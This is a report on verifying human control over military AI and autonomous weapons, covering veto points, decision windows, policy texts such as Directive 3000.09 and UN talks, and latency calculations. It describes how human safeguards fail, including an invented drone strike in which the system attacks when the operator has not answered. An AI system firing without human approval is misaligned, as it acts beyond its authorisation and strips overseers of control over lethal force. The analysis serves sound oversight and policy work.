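# Verifying human control and response-time safeguards in military AI systems

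## What a human safeguard is and what verifying it means

Armed forces use software to find targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry them out. States have debated these autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described an emerging consensus in those talks that people must keep responsibility for the use of force. It also found that proposals differ on how and when a person should exercise control.

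A human safeguard is a person with the power to refuse or stop an attack, together with the equipment, training and orders needed to use that power. Verifying the safeguard means finding out whether the person can actually refuse or stop an attack when a particular system is in use.

### Kinds of system and kinds of human role

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The SMArt 155, an artillery munition, is one example. Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns against harm from weapons, explains in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) that with such weapons, a commander chooses an area, the weapon's sensors search it for something like the heat of a vehicle engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches. The definition doesn't require AI, and it excludes drones that a pilot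 flies and fires remotely.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry added that letting the same aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" (quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots*, 2013). A decision-support system and a weapon that attacks on its own can therefore have very similar hardware. The line between decision-support systems and software that only presents information can also be unclear. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that software which merges sensor feeds into one picture for a commander recommends nothing, though it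 may well influence what the commander decides.

Human roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. The British government said in 2012 that its Reaper drones released weapons only on the crew's command. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person intervenes. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, give the example of protection systems on ground vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons of this general kind. A person decides when to switch the weapon on, watches it, and can switch it off, but does not approve each shot.

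Decision-support systems normally have a human in the loop, while autonomous weapons have a human on the loop or, like the SMArt 155 after launch, no human involved.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects the common forms of both human approval and human veto. He objects to a short veto period because the attack goes ahead by default, which he thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He also objects to software that picks one target and waits for approval, arguing that people tend to approve what the machine offers. Even if one doesn't accept his verdict, requiring a human to approve an attack does not ensure that the person judges the target independently.

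### One strike from sensor to impact

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an invented drone strike. The example is useful because the strike goes wrong. The times below are measured from the alert.

1. Before the alert, the drone's sensors pick up a vehicle in a remote place, and its software identifies the passengers as enemy forces.
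2. At 0 seconds the operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. The software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds.
3. At 12 seconds the operator is still deliberating.
4. At 14 seconds, with no approval and no rejection, the drone attacks.
5. Six noncombatants die.

A veto point is a step at which a named person can refuse or stop an attack before it takes effect. The authorisation request is the obvious one here. Real strikes may have others, such as when a commander or lawyer clears the target beforehand, when a crew member releases the weapon, or when someone can still divert a missile in flight.

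The point of no return is the last moment at which a refusal can still prevent the effect. If nobody can call the missile off, that moment is the launch, at 14 seconds. The decision window runs from when a person first sees the proposed attack to the point of no return, so here it also lasts 14 seconds. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the missile flies for 20 seconds and accepts an abort command until 5 seconds before impact. The point of no return then moves to 29 seconds after the alert, and the window roughly doubles.

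Decision latency, which has to be compared with the window, is the time a person and the connecting equipment take to notice, check, decide and carry out a refusal. The equipment counts because the sensor, the computer and the weapon may be in different places. Article 36 describes a drone, a computer almost anywhere in the world and a weapon at a third location acting together over communications links, and a refusal would have to travel over those links too.

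In Trabucco's story, the 15-second deadline is itself a prediction by the software, so the software sets how long the operator has to check its output. The request on the screen suggests a human in the loop, but the drone fires when nobody answers, as a system with a human on the loop would. An inspector who saw only the screen would misclassify it. To classify it correctly, someone has to leave a request unanswered in a test and watch what the system does.

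### Five conditions for a real veto

Several authors have listed what a person needs in order to control a weapon. Five conditions are enough for the narrower case of a veto: the person has the relevant information, has enough time, can recognise an error and is free to refuse, and the refusal stops the attack. Any of these conditions can fail even when a person approves the attack as procedure requires.

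One part of a human safeguard is the information the operator has. Article 36 imagines a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person approves every shot without judging any of them. Researchers disagree about how much the operator should know. Sharkey asks for full awareness of the target area and its context. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without that since at least the invention of the catapult, and ask instead for enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Their standard is lower but easier to verify, because an evaluator can write down in advance what information a lawful decision about a given type of target requires, and then check whether the operator had it.

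A response-time safeguard can fail just as inconspicuously. If Trabucco's operator had pressed "approve" at the thirteenth second, still undecided, the records would contain a human authorisation even though the vehicle had received no more scrutiny than before. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the Geneva expert group that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to intervene. The ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", and added that the design must allow a person to intervene in time.

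No fixed number of seconds works as a threshold, though. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on another aircraft, and few people would say that the pilot lacks control. The time available should be judged against how much there is to check, and a vehicle heading for a residential area probably leaves more to check than a hostile jet.

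An operator with a clear picture and ten minutes to study it may still miss the software's mistake. Sharkey gives the example of people loading rakes onto a truck who look, to a hurried observer, as if they are loading rifles. If the software has already marked the group as fighters, the observer may see rifles and approve. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject that output more than its accuracy warrants, and an operator who rejects everything is not recognising errors either. Trabucco's article suggests that an operator whose display reads "95 percent probability of an enemy" may respond differently from one whose display reads "5 percent probability that it is not", although the two mean the same thing.

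Freedom to refuse is the condition that published lists tend to leave out. It is not a separate item in Sharkey's list, Roff and Moyes's, or Horowitz and Scharre's. Article 36 comes close in a footnote, remarking that choosing to obey the law has value only if one was free to choose otherwise. For example, an analyst might review proposed targets under a commander who expects a certain number by evening. Approving a target takes one click, while rejecting one takes a written justification and an awkward telephone call. The analyst doubts one of the targets and has the information and time to see why, but approves it anyway. An engineer who examined the equipment might find nothing wrong, because the pressure comes from the organisation.

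Finally, the refusal has to stop the attack. A commander might approve a search area for a SMArt 155 and fire, and a school bus might then drive into the area. The commander may see the bus and want to call the weapon off, but has no further control over what it strikes. Article 36 names a school bus among the vehicles whose engine heat such a weapon might mistake for a valid target.

Sharkey would require a means to suspend or abort any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody has ever been able to recall a thrown rock, and that such a rule would outlaw whole classes of accepted weapons. They are right, but a weaker requirement avoids this objection. At least one veto point must come before the point of no return, and a refusal there must actually halt the attack. If nobody can recall the weapon, human control depends entirely on the approval before launch and on how small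 an area and how short a time the weapon has to search.

### Meaningful human control and the dispute over it

Diplomats and campaigners call this standard "meaningful human control", which requires human involvement to be effective and not merely formal. Horowitz and Scharre credit the first use of the phrase to the group Article 36, in its April 2013 paper on British policy. A few weeks earlier, a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared his promise with the ministry's doctrine note, according to which an aircraft firing without human authorisation could be "entirely legal" if its controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The group concluded that "human control" needed to be defined. It asked for control over each individual attack, with adequate information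 for the operator and the planners, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over an attack, a weapon or certain functions of a weapon.

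A more serious objection is that the concept adds nothing to the existing law of war. Trabucco argues this for each of the three requirements. The law already obliges attackers to gather information about a target and about the effects of their weapon. She grants that a positive human action counts as control, but says it gives up the advantage that would make an army want an autonomous weapon. Accountability comes after the attack, so it has no effect on how the weapon behaves. She adds that the law requires weapons to comply with existing rules but does not explicitly require human control. Article 36 concedes that the law lacks this explicit requirement, and treats its absence as a reason to add it.

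Even if the objection is correct and the law needs no addition, somebody still has to establish whether a given operator had the information the law requires at the time, and the legal duty contains no method for doing so. Article 36 raised this problem about Britain's legal reviews of new weapons, arguing that if human involvement is a condition for passing the review, the reviewers have to define it. Boulanin and colleagues go further towards a test. They start from the legal need for a user to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them, and derive three sorts of measure: limits on the weapon's targets, area and running time; control of the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out; and human supervision with the power to intervene. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. None of these has become a settled standard.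 Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reviewed the attempts and found that explicit guidelines for putting the concept into practice were still missing.

Trabucco also proposes looking for human control across a weapon's whole life, including in the choices of its designers and of the planners who decide where to send it. Those choices matter a great deal. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* counters that earlier input cannot replace control by the user during an attack, since the necessary judgements depend on the circumstances. That seems right for a veto, because a designer cannot see who is in the vehicle.

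The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues report. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument but did not order negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Three claims that need different evidence

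A government that says people control its weapons may mean that a rule requires human control, that engineers have built a control into the system, or that the control works in use.

Policy documents, doctrine and ministers' statements are evidence of whether a rule exists. They can also show that a rule is less firm than it sounds, as the British doctrine note did for Lord Astor's promise. They do not show what an aircraft does when its crew fails to answer a request.

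The evidence for a built-in control is technical and consists of design documents, inspection of the interface, timing calculations and tests of the system. Horowitz and Scharre include design and testing, along with operator training, in their definition of meaningful human control. Technical evidence can show conclusively, without battlefield data, that a safeguard fails. If the decision window is 14 seconds and the fastest possible refusal takes 20, the veto cannot work in that case. Showing that a refusal could arrive in time is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the operator may still not refuse.

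Whether the control works in use depends on people under particular orders and pressures, and the evidence is harder to get. Experiments show how people tend to treat a machine's advice, but the subjects are often not soldiers and have nothing at stake. Training results better reflect the actual operators. Accident inquiries and reports from wars describe real use, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Operational records could give the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change. A low rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that reviewers are approving everything. To tell which, testers can insert a known wrong recommendation, called a seeded error, in a drill or a harmless live check and see whether anyone catches it.

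Outsiders can seldom see such records. Public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in an individual attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

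## What policies promise and what in them can be tested

Policy documents are usually the easiest evidence for an outsider to get, but they help verify a system only if they contain a requirement that the system could fail. A tester can check "The operator can switch the weapon off" by pressing the switch and watching what happens. "Commanders will exercise appropriate judgement" cannot be tested unless another text defines what would be inappropriate. The main government texts contain both kinds of sentence, but none gives a minimum time for a human decision, a maximum rate of missed errors or a maximum workload for an operator.

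### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, a phrase the glossary does not define.

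The directive permits autonomous weapon systems without requiring a human in the loop, but it sets conditions, several of which are specific enough to test.

One clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get further input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a square of two kilometres a side for ten minutes. A tester can hide the target and check whether the munition stops or requests instructions when the time is up. If it keeps searching, it fails. The commander sets the time limit, though, so a vague order leaves little to test against. The clause also limits only how long the weapon may act, not how long a person has to decide, so a weapon that fires two seconds after showing its operator a target could comply fully.

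The glossary contains the nearest thing to a response-time requirement. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, one with a human on the loop, must let the operator intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A tester could measure how long an intervention takes and how much damage occurs in that time, but someone else would have to decide how much is unacceptable. The definition also allows some damage before the intervention takes effect, so it doesn't guarantee a veto point.

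The directive requires an interface that trained operators can understand, that reports the system's status and that gives clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. An evaluator can check that the procedures exist and work, but the directive sets no time within which deactivation must succeed. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. An inspector can ask for the certificate. However, the directive sets no pass mark and doesn't mention automation bias, so an operator could hold a valid certificate without ever having faced a wrong recommendation in training.

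Testing must be realistic, include an adversary who adapts, and give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. Programme offices could apply that phrase to very different amounts of testing. An office that wants 90 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than one time in ten needs 22 independent trials without a failure, while one that wants 95 percent confidence that it fails less than one time in a hundred needs 299.

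Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, that official works with the department's chief AI officer on testable versions of the department's ethical principles. Programme documents that the public can't see may therefore contain numbers that the directive doesn't.

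An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials verify that the design includes what people need to exercise judgement. Before fielding, a slightly different group of three verifies that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise it. The second review is much more demanding because it requires a demonstration, while a drawing of a feature such as an abort button could satisfy the first.

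Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from both reviews. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects rather than people. Exempt weapons still need testing and trained operators. But operators of supervised defences are likely to have the least time to intervene, and no senior official has to confirm that they can do so in that time. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

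The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how they are meant to be used. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. An engineer could inspect such a weapon and find nothing that prevents autonomous attack, so evidence that crews follow the restrictions has to come from how units behave.

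Policy coverage of decision-support systems is even weaker. The directive covers a weapon's built-in software that cues targets to an operator, but excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A separate program that produces a list of targets for a headquarters seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. The targeting software and the people who approve its output would then come under the same rule as the missile.

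### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to speed up their use of AI and ensure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". The fact sheet includes no measure of controllability.

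In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Most of the directive's testable clauses cover testing and fielding, so a new edition could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still be much weaker.

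The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Military Times cited it as the Pentagon's policy in mid-September, after the deadline had passed, and no replacement had become public by the start of December 2026. This is weak evidence, because the Pentagon recently changed a related document without announcing it. In April it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* recounts that the change became public only in June, when Bloomberg obtained the text.

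The new doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move towards what this report calls a human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Because this passage describes a possible future, it sets no requirement that a present system could breach. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them.

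### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 contains deadlines, which an auditor can check by comparing dates. The memorandum orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for managers of military programmes, lists the strategy's seven priority projects and its 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, which is meant to get new commercial models to military users within about a month of release.

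The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the strategy in October. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes new development timelines and an instruction to measure how AI affects the mission. It also reports that the department wants models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use, which has led to disputes over AI companies' contract terms. Neither GAO nor Courtney mentions a target for how much time an operator needs or how many errors they should catch.

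That imbalance could affect safeguards indirectly. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, quotes Hegseth's instruction to reimagine existing procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written. Redesigning a targeting procedure can remove a step where someone checked the target. If the new procedure must be shown to be faster, but nothing in the strategy requires anyone to measure the check, its loss may go unrecorded.

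### British policy

Britain and NATO use similar language. Joint Service Publication 936, the British military's rulebook on dependable AI, requires "appropriate human oversight". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents the national texts side by side.

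Under the 2022 statement, human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A supervisor may be able to stop an attack that is going wrong, but someone who only set the limits may be no more able to intervene than a commander who has fired a SMArt 155. Both arrangements can count as context-appropriate, so an inspector who confirmed that a British weapon met the policy would still not know whether anyone could stop it.

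In 2026 a debate opened in Britain on whether to drop the rule that a human always chooses the target. The military case for dropping it resembles the argument in the American doctrine that waiting for a person may mean losing to fast or numerous threats. But the rule is unusually easy to test, because a single attack on a target that no person had chosen would break it. Replacing it with "context-appropriate involvement" would give an army more freedom to adapt, but outsiders would lose their clearest way of showing that the army had broken its commitment. Even the strict rule can be met with little human judgment, since a person who accepts the top item on a software-generated list has formally chosen the target.

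### The Political Declaration and the Geneva draft

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and several dozen states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers a broader range of military AI than Directive 3000.09, including decision-support systems.

The declaration's training clause addresses inattentive approvers more directly than anything in the American directive. Under this clause, states should train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' capabilities and limits, make judgements suited to the context and mitigate the risk of automation bias. This covers the officer who approves a strike as well as the operator at the screen. A training school could test the training by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the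 trainees catch. However, the declaration doesn't call for such a test, and a state could satisfy the wording with a lecture on automation bias.

The draft text of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons also calls for states to reduce automation bias among operators. It lists this alongside measures the group endorsed in 2023, such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. The word "reduce" doesn't set an acceptable level of bias. If operators approved 40 of 100 wrong recommendations before a training course and 38 after it (invented figures), the course reduced the bias, assuming the drop wasn't due to chance, but few people would regard those operators as a reliable safeguard.

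The limits on target, time and area are easier to verify, provided that a state writes down its limits for each weapon. An inspector could then compare the written limits with the settings in the software. The draft doesn't set the limits itself.

The group reached consensus on these elements but did not settle their legal form. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged the treaty's review conference to turn them into a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference, which met from 16 November until early on 21 November, instead gave the experts a two-year mandate that includes recommending whether the instrument should be binding.

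Much of the argument was about the word "negotiate". Some delegations refused to accept it, so the mandate uses "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Most states at the talks favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was still open. According to Anews, she also regretted that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. Because the conference meets only every five years, the missed review is a poor sign for its ability to police a new instrument.

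### Nuclear launch

The simplest pledges concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included a similar clause, but it was removed from the version that states endorsed in November 2023.

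None of these pledges comes with an inspection, a shared test or a duty to report, and no outsider can currently tell whether a state is keeping them. They do carry political weight, and a leader who openly broke one would probably face some political consequences. The 2022 wording covers the information that reaches a leader, whereas the Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision. Under the narrower wording, a president who orders a launch because software has misread a sensor still controls the decision. Checking the broader pledge would require examining early-warning and command systems, which are among the most secret equipment any state owns.

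### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Observable requirement | Measure or threshold stated | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: human judgement | Demonstration before fielding that interface, training and doctrine allow it | None; "appropriate" | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt |
| Directive 3000.09: time and area | Weapon stops or seeks operator input if it cannot finish within the intended limits | Commander and operator set the limits | Pentagon testers and reviewers |
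| Directive 3000.09: supervised weapons | Operator can end an attack | Before "unacceptable" damage; no time given | Pentagon testers; no senior review for most defensive uses |
| Directive 3000.09: training | Certificate for operators | No pass mark or error rate | The military service that owns the weapon |
| US law on waivers of the directive | Notice with reasons, description and duration | 30 days | Congressional defence committees |
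| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Prompt access to new AI models | 30 days; nothing comparable for human control | The Pentagon, with GAO audits |
| British policy | Human supervision, or human-set operating limits | None; "context-appropriate" | Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration | Training on system limits and automation bias | None | Each state for itself |
| UN draft text | Limits on targets, time and area; action against automation bias | None | No inspecting body |
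| Nuclear launch pledges | Human control of the launch decision | None | Nobody outside the state |

The entry on waivers comes from a law summarised in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law gives people outside the Pentagon a definite requirement to enforce, but its 30-day period starts when a waiver is signed and is unrelated to how long an operator has to respond.

### Whether the rules should contain numbers

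The United States defended its wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, arguing that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, type of warfare or function within a weapon. This is a serious argument, since a 60-second minimum for every operator would rule out decisions like the fighter pilot's, which must be made in seconds. The minimum might also encourage a headquarters to treat 60 seconds as enough for a strike on an apartment block, where checking who is inside could take hours. Publishing thresholds would create a military risk too, because an enemy who knew the workload at which operators must stop could try to push them past it.

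Critics reply that an undefined term can't constrain anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition of the directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 edition, and the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms limits, noted that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update and Scharre's co-author on the work on meaningful human control, had told reporters that the update was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon "a common understanding" of the directive, according to Breaking Defense (2023), but it didn't provide one for the directive's central phrase.

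The critics are right about the wording, but a policy could meet their objection without setting one number for all weapons. It could require each programme to set its own figures before testing begins: how long an operator needs for a given kind of target, what share of seeded errors the operator must catch, and how many targets one person may handle in an hour. A ship's defence system and a headquarters could then have entirely different figures, and either could fail to meet its own. Such a rule could accommodate the tests that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, recommended to a congressional commission. According to Military Times, she wanted testing to cover realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt the system. The directive's provision for minimum thresholds partly does what such a rule would do, but doesn't clearly cover the operator's performance.

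Secrecy is the harder problem, although an independent official can still hold a programme to a classified figure by comparing it with the test results. The public can't currently find out even which weapons have gone through the directive's review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department still disclosed little.

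### What a document can prove

The text of a policy can settle some questions. Directive 3000.09 shows that American policy allows autonomous weapons and that certain supervised defences need no senior review. It also undercuts a public assurance, as the British doctrine note undercuts Lord Astor's promise. When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the rules don't require it. The directive permits autonomous selection and attack, so the department could change its practice without breaking the rules.

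Policy documents are poor evidence that anyone follows them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including automatic target recognition, about six "Responsible AI" tenets that the department adopted in 2021. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten projects out of 378 reported uses of AI, it relied on the officials' own answers, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, also distinguished the tenets, which are guidance in a memo, from a department instruction.

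The Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps projects apply the tenets, but had filled only three by February 2026. Even a legal duty may not ensure that a policy is carried out. Federal law obliges the Pentagon to run a centre on protecting civilians, yet in May 2026 its inspector general found that the wider programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Someone who read only the 2022 policy that created the programme would have concluded that the committee was still meeting.

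## Calculating whether a veto can arrive in time

The policies do not specify how long an operator needs, but an engineer can estimate the decision latency for a particular weapon and compare it with the decision window.

### Splitting up the latency

Latency is easier to measure in stages. The times below are invented, for an operator who refuses a proposed strike on a truck.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
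|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees the alert | 3 s |
| Understanding | The operator works out which truck it concerns and why the software chose it | 4 s |
| Checking | The operator compares the software's label with the video | 7 s |
| Deciding | The operator concludes that the truck may be civilian | 3 s |
| Acting | The operator finds and presses the reject button | 1 s |
| Transmission | The refusal reaches the weapon, and the attack stops | 2 s |

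A manufacturer that quotes only the time from the button press to the stop would account for 3 of these 20 seconds. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) similarly divides the time a person spends on each of several robots into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command was a minor part of that time.

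Transmission can take much longer if complex software sits between the operator and the machine. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured the delay when language models passed an operator's commands to a robot. The median was 4.4 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 5.9 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's delays exceeded 13.0 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for Gemini. If a designer had allowed ten seconds for this stage, GPT-4o-mini would have exceeded the limit more often, despite its lower median. In a run with a Claude model that didn't cache earlier text, the median delay grew from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in the session. A short acceptance test would not have detected this increase. These were civilian robots, and a weapon's abort link should be much simpler. The paper recommends leaving time-critical stops to simple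 monitors on board the robot.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the decision window is 30 seconds and the latency follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5 (all invented). This means the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. The lognormal distribution is a natural first choice for delays because they can't be negative, and most are moderate while a few are very long.

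To find the share of refusals that arrive in time, one calculates how far the deadline lies above the median:

(ln 30 − ln 20) / 0.5 = 0.81 standard deviations

About 79 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so about one refusal in five would come too late. The mean latency is 22.7 seconds, so a programme manager could still truthfully report that the average refusal takes 23 seconds and that operators have 30.

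The window would have to be about 46 seconds for 95 percent of refusals to arrive in time, and 64 seconds for 99 percent. The alternative is to make the latency more consistent. Halving the log standard deviation to 0.25 would get 95 percent of refusals in within the original 30 seconds without changing the median. Fixing occasional long delays, such as an alert hidden behind another window on the screen, may therefore help more than making every step slightly faster.

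The lognormal shape is an assumption, and it matters most for the slowest cases, which testers see least often. A curve fitted to twenty practice refusals provides very little information about the slowest one in a hundred. Real latencies could also form two clusters, one for operators who were watching the screen and another for those who were on the telephone.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (*Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, 2026) simulated a coastal defence against small drones in which a human supervisor had to authorise each interception. They ran 20 simulations at each supervisor delay (0, 5, 10 and 20 seconds). The interception went ahead in every run with a delay of 10 seconds or less, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and the software treated each confirmed sighting as valid for 10 seconds afterwards, so authorisation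 had to arrive within about 18.5 seconds.

More than half of that window came from a software setting. Raising the setting would give the supervisor more time, but would also let the system act on older evidence. Borghoff and colleagues recommend considering the expected human decision time when choosing the setting. Their simulation couldn't measure that time, because the supervisor was a program with a fixed delay. Twenty successes in twenty runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 84 percent.

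In a 2026 proposal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. It bases this on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe, neither of which involves checking who is inside a building. ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process and override a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. With the invented latencies above, only about 3 refusals in 1,000 would arrive within five seconds. ARI presents the minimum as a precondition for oversight, not a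 guarantee of it, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

### From a timely refusal to a stopped attack

Arriving in time is one of several things that have to go right. Suppose the operator recognises a wrong recommendation with probability 0.7, then refuses it with probability 0.9, that the refusal arrives in time with probability 0.79, and that the stop mechanism works with probability 0.98. The chance that all four happen is:

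0.7 × 0.9 × 0.79 × 0.98 ≈ 0.49

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the safeguard stops about 24 of them, and the other 26 or so attacks go ahead.

The calculation also helps show which improvement would do the most good. Extending the window alone, even without limit, would stop 31 of the 50, while raising recognition from 0.7 to 0.95 in the original window would stop 33. However, the 0.7 is a placeholder, and only experiments can provide a measured value.

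Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each one describes cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Testers who measure timing in one exercise and recognition in another are assuming that the two are unrelated, which may well be wrong. For example, half the operators might be hasty, with 98 percent of their refusals in time but only 50 percent of errors recognised, while the other half are careful, with 60 percent in time and 90 percent recognised. The averages are still 79 and 70 percent, but the safeguard stops about 23 wrong attacks.

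The link can also run the other way. If half the errors are obvious (98 percent in time, 95 percent recognised) and half are subtle (60 and 45 percent), the total rises to about 26, slightly better than the simple product, but only about 6 of the 25 subtle errors are stopped. Testers who planted only obvious errors would greatly overestimate how well the veto works.

A second reviewer with the same 0.49 chance would raise the number stopped to about 37 if the two reviewers failed independently, but their failures probably won't be independent if both are looking at the same mislabelled video.

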